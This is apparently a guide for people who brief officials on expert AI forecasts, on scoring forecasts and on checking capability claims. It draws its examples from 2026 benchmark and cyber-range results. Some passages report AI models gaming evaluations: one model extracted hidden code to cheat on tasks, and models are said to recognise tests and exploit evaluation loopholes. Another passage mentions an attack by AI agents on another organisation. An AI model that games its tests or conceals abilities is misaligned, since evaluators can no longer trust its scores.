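Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers about the future of AI. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have some of the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments on world events. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

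In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AGI would exist. It used a strict definition of AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, for no more than five times what a person would cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

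The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, which they consider 80% likely. Taking that into account, the overall chance is about 40% by 2050, and the experts' 25% chance by 2039 becomes 20%. A briefing can easily omit the condition, and a legislator who hears only that experts expect AGI in 2050 will assume that they see an even chance by then.

The AI Futures Project, which models the speed of AI progress, forecasts a different event, the arrival of an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This event concerns one profession at one company, and it could happen decades before a machine outperforms strong professionals in every office job. The project's forecasts had become slightly earlier since its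 previous update.

The table also includes forecasts of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks.

| Event | Who answered | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, under the strict definition | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2050 |
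| The same | Its superforecasters | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2047 |
| AI has human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' practitioners | 2032 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2030 |
| The same | Its superforecasters | 2028 |
| The same | Its sample of the public | 2037 |

All three groups answered the same question about the eight-hour tasks, so the seven-year gap between the public and the experts reflects a real difference in expectations. The experts may still be too cautious. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours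 from there requires fewer than one and a half more doublings, so if that takes until 2030, each doubling will take more than two years.

An earlier forecast by the same panel was already too low when the institute reported it. In late 2025 the institute asked how well the best AI system would score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. According to a note under the article, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem was therefore worth almost seven percentage points, and earlier models had between them already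 solved three. The forecast was clearly too low, but such a small test is weak evidence of how far off it was.

An earlier, larger test showed the same error. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on long-term risks, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the shorter-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament reports that participants underestimated AI systems' scores on three well-known benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters most of all. Across all subjects, however, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists performed about equally well, so neither group would have been a reliably better standard for comparison.

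It is safer to treat an expert forecast as a range than to move every date forward because of these errors. The errors concern benchmark scores, and a system can do well on a benchmark long before it can replace people at work. Experts have also predicted progress too early, as they did with self-driving cars in 2016. A legislator who expects AGI in 2040 is ten years ahead of the panel's median, but her date is well within what the median expert considers possible, so a briefer has no need to correct her. If she is certain that AGI will never arrive, or that it will arrive next year, the briefer has grounds to ask why.

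### Facts, definitions and values

Much of the 18-year gap between the security practitioners' 2032 and the expert panel's 2050 may come from different definitions rather than different knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about a system that costs less than a certain amount, beats strong professionals in every occupation and convinces most of a panel. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not set those conditions. The institute's own description also varies, since a footnote to its article gives the standard as beating the top human performance rather than the 90th percentile. To find out how much of the gap is real, a briefer can give the audience the expert panel's exact wording and compare only those answers with the experts'.

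Definitions of catastrophe differ even more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26% of their respondents gave it a probability of at least 10%. For a later round of its panel, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, which is over 800 million people, or about 80 times as many. Someone could give the smaller catastrophe a much higher probability than the larger one without changing her beliefs.

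Some questions that divide an audience have no factual answer. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how high a risk of catastrophe people would accept in exchange for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% said less than 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. Two officers who agree that the risk is 5% can therefore disagree about what to do. A lecture on what AI can do will not settle their dispute, and a briefer who treats either officer as ignorant will lose that officer's attention.

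Groups with similar forecasts about AI can still hold different views on policy. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults the same questions about whether AI systems will ever feel and perceive things (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median probability that such a system would exist by 2034 was 25% among researchers and 30% among the public. The two groups' overall forecasts did not differ significantly, but 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system, compared with 17% of the researchers.

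Values may explain much of that difference, but some of it probably comes from beliefs about danger. Of the public, 59% thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, compared with 46% of the researchers. Dreksler and colleagues also found that most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think so for any of the abilities in the survey. A briefing could usefully address the public's belief, because an official who shares it may underestimate an AI system by assuming that a machine without feelings cannot do a judge's work.

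Asking whether AI will be good or bad overall mixes facts and values. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts but only 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The gap was wider on whether AI will make people better at difficult decisions (58.3% of experts and 36.9% of the public thought so), but about two thirds of each group expected people to get worse at relationships. Someone who cares more about close relationships than about decision-making could accept all the experts' forecasts and still expect the overall effect to be bad. The narrower questions are more useful to a briefer, who can ask what evidence supports each expectation.

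The three kinds of disagreement came up together in a 2019 debate in Idaho. Jacobson and colleagues describe a bill on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Its supporters argued that the software might be racially biased, and opponents denied it. This disagreement was about facts, but it touched on party loyalties, and no study was likely to settle it during the session. The sponsor then dropped the requirement to show that the software was free from bias and kept the requirement to make its workings public. The amended bill passed unanimously, so members who disagreed about whether the software was biased still agreed that the public should be able to check.

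Experts can also agree about a measurement and disagree about what follows from it. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute studied this in a pilot with 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. They described several hypothetical results and asked each person how much AI progress would then speed up and how society would change. A briefer can ask an audience a similar question, such as "If a model did a month of a programmer's work without help, what would you expect to happen in the following year?" If listeners expect very little to happen, the discussion should start with the consequences of programming ability, because more evidence of the ability itself would not address their doubt.

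### Writing a questionnaire for a briefing

A short questionnaire before a briefing shows what the audience believes, and repeating the questions afterwards shows whether the briefing changed anything. The questionnaire should have separate parts for knowledge, forecasts and values. Only answers about knowledge and forecasts can turn out wrong. The value questions, such as how much risk would be acceptable, help the briefer recognise disputes that evidence will not resolve.

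*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for the part on knowledge. The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios, based on publicly reported incidents, in which a fictional chatbot called Waso goes wrong. The invented name kept people's opinions of ChatGPT from affecting their answers. Eight specialists independently judged what kind of failure each scenario showed, and the researchers reclassified two scenarios as a result. Without such a check, a briefer who writes the answer key alone will measure only how far the audience agrees with the briefer.

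When Li and colleagues gave the scenarios to 960 people in the United States, most recognised failures that are visible in the output, such as invented facts. They often missed failures that begin earlier, for example in how a developer collected its data. A legislator who has learned to check a chatbot's references may miss them too. Scenarios can reveal this gap, unlike a question such as "How well do you understand AI?"

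For the part on forecasts, each question needs a yes-or-no outcome, a deadline and a source that will settle it. A committee might receive questions like these:

- By 30 June 2027, will METR report a model that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success?
- By 30 June 2027, will an AI company publicly confirm that one of its agents entered another organisation's computers without permission?
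- By 30 June 2027, will this state enact a law that requires AI companies to report serious incidents?
- By 30 June 2027, will the Forecasting Research Institute publish a median expert date for AGI earlier than 2045?

Respondents answer each question with a probability from 0% to 100%. The instructions should explain what happens to a question if its source stops publishing, since otherwise a "no" might mean only that METR stopped measuring.

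Asking for the probability of an event by a fixed date is better than asking for the year in which it becomes 50% likely. Dreksler and colleagues tried both versions and found no significant difference in the median forecasts. But people who were asked for a year could not answer "never", and a year is harder to score than a probability.

The wording should also refer to the event itself. In an early round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, but the two can differ. If every panelist is sure that a quarter of the panel will pick the fastest scenario, the answer is 25%, even if none of them thinks that scenario could happen. Readers pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its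 report and the announcement post, *Introducing LEAP*.

### Scoring the answers

Once the deadline has passed, the Brier score shows how good the forecasts were. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the probability the respondent gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Some authors add up the errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles these scores, so it helps to check which version a publication uses.

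Suppose a questionnaire asks for the probabilities of ten events, and seven of them happen. An overconfident legislator gives each event 95%, while a well-calibrated colleague gives each one 70%. After the briefing, the overconfident legislator lowers all ten answers to 80%.

| Respondent | Answer to each question | Seven events that happened | Three that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
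| Overconfident, before the briefing | 95% | 7 × 0.05² = 0.0175 | 3 × 0.95² = 2.7075 | 2.725 ÷ 10 = 0.273 |
| Overconfident, after the briefing | 80% | 7 × 0.20² = 0.28 | 3 × 0.80² = 1.92 | 2.20 ÷ 10 = 0.220 |
| Well calibrated | 70% | 7 × 0.30² = 0.63 | 3 × 0.70² = 1.47 | 2.10 ÷ 10 = 0.210 |
| Always answers 50% | 50% | 7 × 0.50² = 1.75 | 3 × 0.50² = 0.75 | 2.50 ÷ 10 = 0.250 |

Before the briefing, the overconfident legislator scored worse than someone who answered 50% to every question, even though both legislators thought every event more likely than not. Nearly all of the penalty came from the three events that did not happen. The briefing lowered the overconfident legislator's score from 0.273 to 0.220, though every answer stayed above 50%.

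The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is p and a respondent reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when q equals p. If the true probability is 70% and the respondent reports 95%, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.0625, which rounds to the 0.273 in the table. A legislator who exaggerates to sound decisive can therefore expect a worse score.

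Calibration alone is a modest achievement, since the colleague who answered 70% throughout was calibrated but showed no sign of knowing which events would happen. A third legislator might give 100% to five events, all of which happen, and 40% to the other five, of which two happen. She would also be perfectly calibrated, but her score would be 0.12 because she could tell the likely events from the doubtful ones. A briefing that only teaches people to be less sure will bring them closer to 0.21, and they have to learn something about AI to get near 0.12.

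For comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 on a Forecasting Research Institute leaderboard and the AI model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. A committee should not expect to match those scores, or worry if it does not, because easy questions produce low scores for everyone and only scores on the same questions are comparable.

With only ten questions, luck can also strongly affect the scores. If each event really has a 70% chance and the events are independent, nine or ten of them will happen about 15% of the time, and the legislator who said 95% will then score better than the one who said 70%. Adding questions on different matters reduces this problem, but adding respondents does not, since they all face the same ten outcomes. The questions need to cover different matters because five questions about benchmark scores, for example, may all turn out "yes"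 because of one new model, and would then provide little more information than a single question.

The news can also change people's answers between the two questionnaires. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues closed their survey on 15 July 2026, just before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If a briefer had collected answers before and after that week, a sharp rise in concern about control might have looked like the effect of the briefing. To guard against this, the briefer can create a comparison group by dividing the audience at random into two sessions a week apart. Everyone answers the first questionnaire before the earlier session and the second between the sessions. If the people still waiting for their briefing change their answers just as much as those who have had it, the news was probably responsible.

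The Brier scores are available only months later, too late to improve the briefing, but the briefer can use the first questionnaire immediately. If the answers show that most members already expect rapid progress but cannot recognise a failure in a scenario about their own field, the briefer can drop the slides on how fast AI is improving and spend the hour on failures.

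## Checking a claim about what AI can do

Officials usually hear a capability claim as a single number or verb, such as "it scored 99.9%" or "it can hack", without the conditions of the test. A briefer can recover them by asking, in this order, which system and date the claim refers to, what exactly the test measured, which harness the system ran in, which people it was compared with, how reliably it succeeded, whether the test was sound, who ran the test, and whether results from real work agree. The early questions are often easy to answer from the claim's source, but the last may have no answer yet.

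### Which system, and when

Officials may hear both that chatbots can teach anyone to make a virus and that they are useless in a laboratory. To test such claims, Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into two groups in the summer of 2025 and gave them laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). Anyone who said in 2025 that AI had already turned novices into capable virologists was overclaiming.

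The participants used models from mid-2025, and by October 2026 nobody seemed to have published a comparable trial with newer ones. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at one of the tasks, growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The claim that "AI does not help novices in the laboratory" therefore goes too far in the other direction. A briefer could defend the claim that "in the one randomised trial so far, models from mid-2025 did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the work."

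### What counts as a success

METR's time horizons are easy to misread because they are measured in the hours a skilled person would need, and the model may need far less. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a horizon of 11 hours does not mean that the model ran for 11 hours.

Even with the right definition, somebody has to decide what counts as completing a task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR worked out the 50% time horizon in three ways:

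| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

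A government office that wants to buy a programming assistant should prefer the lowest figure, since a program that passes its tests by cheating is useless to it. Someone assessing a hacking risk might object that breaking a test environment also takes skill, which is hidden when cheating counts as failure. But nobody should quote 270 hours as the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol can do, and anyone who quotes 11.3 hours should include its interval and mention the cheating.

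### The harness

The software around a model during a test, called its harness, can change the score as much as a new model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. OpenAI's launch announcement in September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score on it as 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports both that score and a much lower one.

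ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model computes before it answers. Three of the six settings show the pattern:

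| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

With reasoning effort set to none, Astra did 34 points better in OpenAI's harness than it did at maximum effort in the standard one.

Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same mistake. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement at eight times the older model's score.

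A harness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI had complained about this in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. According to The Decoder, the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but it was right that 7.8% understated what customers would get, because they can switch the two settings on.

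ARC Prize now publishes both figures because they serve different purposes. The standard harness is the fair choice for comparing models from different companies, while an agency that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own software would learn more from the adapter figure. Both scores cover only games with fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

### Which people the comparison uses

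The claim that an AI is "better than humans" is incomplete unless it includes which humans and better at what. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level, which excludes those who failed. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels.

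Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful player, but it was not cheaper. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the $17,332 for that run would have paid for more than 1,300 attempts by people, and the benchmark has far fewer games than that.

Human baselines are scarcer for longer tasks because paying an expert to spend a day or more on a test is expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for hacking tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains that AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings for those. The longest time horizons therefore depend on the weakest human data. AISI is open about this, but a headline may leave it out.

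### How often the system succeeds

The success rate required of a model can change its measured time horizon by a factor of five. In May 2026, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, but only 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80%. The chart caused alarm on social media, and Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, sensibly told readers to calm down and look at what it measures. METR also warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

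How much reliability matters depends on the use. Suppose a clerk's job consists of five tasks in a row and an AI agent completes each with 80% probability. If the failures are independent, the agent completes the whole job only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 50% per task, it would do so 3% of the time. A success rate too low for office work can be enough for an attacker who can try again. If a model breaks into a network in 30% of attempts and its failures do not alert anyone, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵).

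The number of attempts also matters. A system that succeeds in three of ten attempts has an observed success rate of 30%, but with so few attempts its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

### Whether the test was sound

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, on which AI companies competed for two years. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by paying programmers to remove faulty problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

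The 59.4% figure is easy to misquote. It is the share of faulty problems among the 138 that OpenAI picked out because models struggled with them. That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. Nobody knows how many of the other 362 are faulty.

The two defects also push scores in opposite directions. Faulty tests make a good programmer, human or machine, look worse, while a model that has seen a solution can repeat it and look better. Because no one knows how large either effect is for a given model, a briefer cannot correct an old score. It is best to use another benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated SWE-bench Verified "flawed" in September.

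A test can mislead even when its problems are sound. Bengio and colleagues report that models have increasingly learned to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and they warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. A low score on a well-made test is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than it was a few years ago.

### Who ran it

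A company that sells a model has a reason to publish flattering results, though they may still be true. A briefer needs to know whether anyone outside the company has repeated the test, and how free that person was to publish. ARC Prize, for example, has no stake in OpenAI's sales and measured Astra's 99.9% itself.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was more independent than a company's own announcement, but not fully independent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. It also says the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's final judgement was that the model was not far beyond its competitors at software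 and research tasks, and it based this partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

This disclosure is unusually frank, and it would be unfair to hold that against METR when other evaluators may work under similar terms without saying so. A legislator could still learn from it to ask any evaluator, "Who could have stopped you from publishing this?"

### Results outside the test

A test score measures how a model performed under test conditions, while field evidence measures results in real work, where colleagues, deadlines and old software also affect the outcome. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan published in September 2026, estimated that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

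Of the three measurements, a briefer should use the one closest to the decision, which is the 30% for a ministry that wants working software. A salesman would say instead that AI nearly triples a programmer's output, and a sceptic would say that users noticed nothing. The gap between the near-tripling and the 30% does not prove that the extra code was worthless, because people also have to review, test and approve software before releasing it, and AI may not have sped up those steps as much.

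People's own impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. Afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them time, but they had been 19% slower. The trial is good evidence against relying on testimonials, but it is now poor evidence about today's tools because the programmers used models from early 2025.

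Qi and Wang also use a mathematical model to study the effects of such misjudgements. In the model, a worker divides limited effort among projects and relies on an AI system for part of each. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly puts less effort into each project and completes more projects. A worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a better AI system can lead to worse results overall. A worker who underrates it puts too much effort into each project but still benefits from every improvement, only more slowly. This asymmetry follows from the model's assumptions, not from observing workers, and it concerns productivity. It does not show that underrating AI is the safer error in security, where an attacker may judge the same system correctly.

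### A claim from start to finish: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software first.

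Anthropic ran these tests itself, and outsiders could check only a small part of them on the day of the announcement. The company described a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. For many others, it published only a cryptographic fingerprint and promised to reveal the details after a repair. Withholding the details was responsible, since they would help attackers, but it meant that an official had to take the word "thousands" on trust. Anthropic also gave no human baseline for its comparison with "all but the most skilled humans".

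AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in single hacking skills, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

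The simulated network was an easy target. AISI instructed the model to attack and gave it access to the network at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, and that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

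AISI also warned against reading too much into a failure. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

Gary Marcus answered Anthropic on the day after its announcement. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, made three objections:

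- Anthropic's demonstration was easier than a real attack, because a protective layer called sandboxing was off.
- Open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified conditions.
- Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models.

Marcus is right about the demonstration, and AISI's caveats about its own network support him. He took the announcement as proof that governments need to prepare but not as an immediate threat, and nothing in AISI's April results contradicts that.

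His point about open-weight models holds for part of the work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites a start-up, AISLE, which claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is much less than carrying out a whole attack. The Decoder reported that when AISI later compared open and closed models on its simulated networks, the open ones were about seven months behind. On The Last Ones, the open model GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than the model that averaged 16 steps. AISI adds that it had not tuned its tests for open models and may have slightly underestimated them. AISI had earlier found that open models were catching up, but cautioned that it could not predict from this whether they would match the jump that came with Mythos Preview.

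Whether the improvement was "incremental" depends on the benchmark. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport agreed with Marcus that it was, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Those scores also mean that the failure rate fell by about half. And a better model has little room to show its advantage on a benchmark where models already do well. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including some newer and harder ones, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months (1 to 5). Because the intervals overlap, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend.

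Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits a known vulnerability. Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering vulnerabilities much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may have caused the rise, but Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million worth of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, heavily audited software that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model found more than its predecessors had.

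A careful briefer in April 2026 could have defended this statement: "In a government test this month, Claude Mythos Preview took over a small simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It is the first model to do so. The network had no active defenders, and the test does not show whether the model could break into a well-defended organisation." The briefer could have added that Anthropic reported thousands of vulnerabilities and that outsiders had been able to examine only some of them. The briefer would do better to leave out "leap" and "overblown", because each word combines the strong evidence about exploiting vulnerabilities with the weak evidence about finding them.

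### How long the sentence lasts

The April figures were out of date within weeks. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked at results for the early version, while Anthropic's partners were using a stronger one. These people described the early results correctly but used them to judge the stronger version.

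Only part of the caveat about defences stopped applying in December. AISI had spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

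These reports need the same checks. The five hours in Engadget's headline was the time of the fastest run, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The phrase "break in" is also not quite accurate. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, that one important Windows defence was off, and that the network, unlike those of most real companies, used no cloud services. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their risks. But its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said that the results do not prove that AI can reliably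 compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

By December the briefer's statement therefore had to change: "With their safeguards off, two OpenAI models took over a better-secured simulated network in every completed run. They started further inside the network than the testers intended, and no security team was there to stop them." A briefer using the April version would have understated what AI could do, even though that version was true when it was written.

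Change was even faster in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI published in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of the original 50. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported, and soon afterwards it solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. The corrections cannot explain the jump. Even if the best model of 2025 had answered another 42% of the original Tier 4 problems correctly and been wrongly marked down, its true score would have been no higher than 47%. The claim that "AI cannot do research-level mathematics problems" fairly summarized results on that benchmark in the summer of 2025 but was badly wrong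 14 months later.

A rough calculation can give the expected life of such a statement. If the present time horizon is h, the task takes a person a time L, and the horizon doubles every d months, then the task comes within reach after

T = d × log₂(L ÷ h) months.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could do 16-minute hacking tasks with 80% success. An eight-hour task is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings away. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks that models could do was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would have reached eight-hour tasks 23 months after Sonnet 4.5's release, in August 2027. At the rate AISI had estimated the previous November, eight months per doubling, it would have taken 39 months. But by May 2026, eight months after the release, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's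 tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, under the same limit on computation.

Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model for hacking at the time, so the example does not establish a new rate of progress. But it shows that even a forecast that assumes rapid improvement can underestimate it. The formula is best used to decide when to recheck a statement, and a cautious briefer would recheck well before the date it gives.

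Bowman also thought underclaiming was dangerous because people who believe AI is weaker than it is will not prepare for what more powerful systems might do. The December test is an example. An organisation that planned its security around "AI can only attack weakly defended networks" had about eight months before that assumption failed, and large organisations often take longer than that to replace old systems.

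A briefing that will stay in use for a year should give the date and the tested systems whenever it states a limit, and somebody should be responsible for rechecking those statements whenever a major model appears. "No model that AISI had tested by May 2026 had taken over a hardened network" will still be true in December and makes no prediction, whereas "AI cannot take over a hardened network" may no longer be true by then. Critics of hype could object that a briefer who expects every limit to fall will end up overclaiming, since some limits last for years, as those of self-driving cars did, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. That is a fair objection to forecasts, but it doesn't justify stating an old limit in the present tense. Tests of ability cannot show whether a system would ever turn these abilities against people.

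## Checking a claim that AI could escape human control

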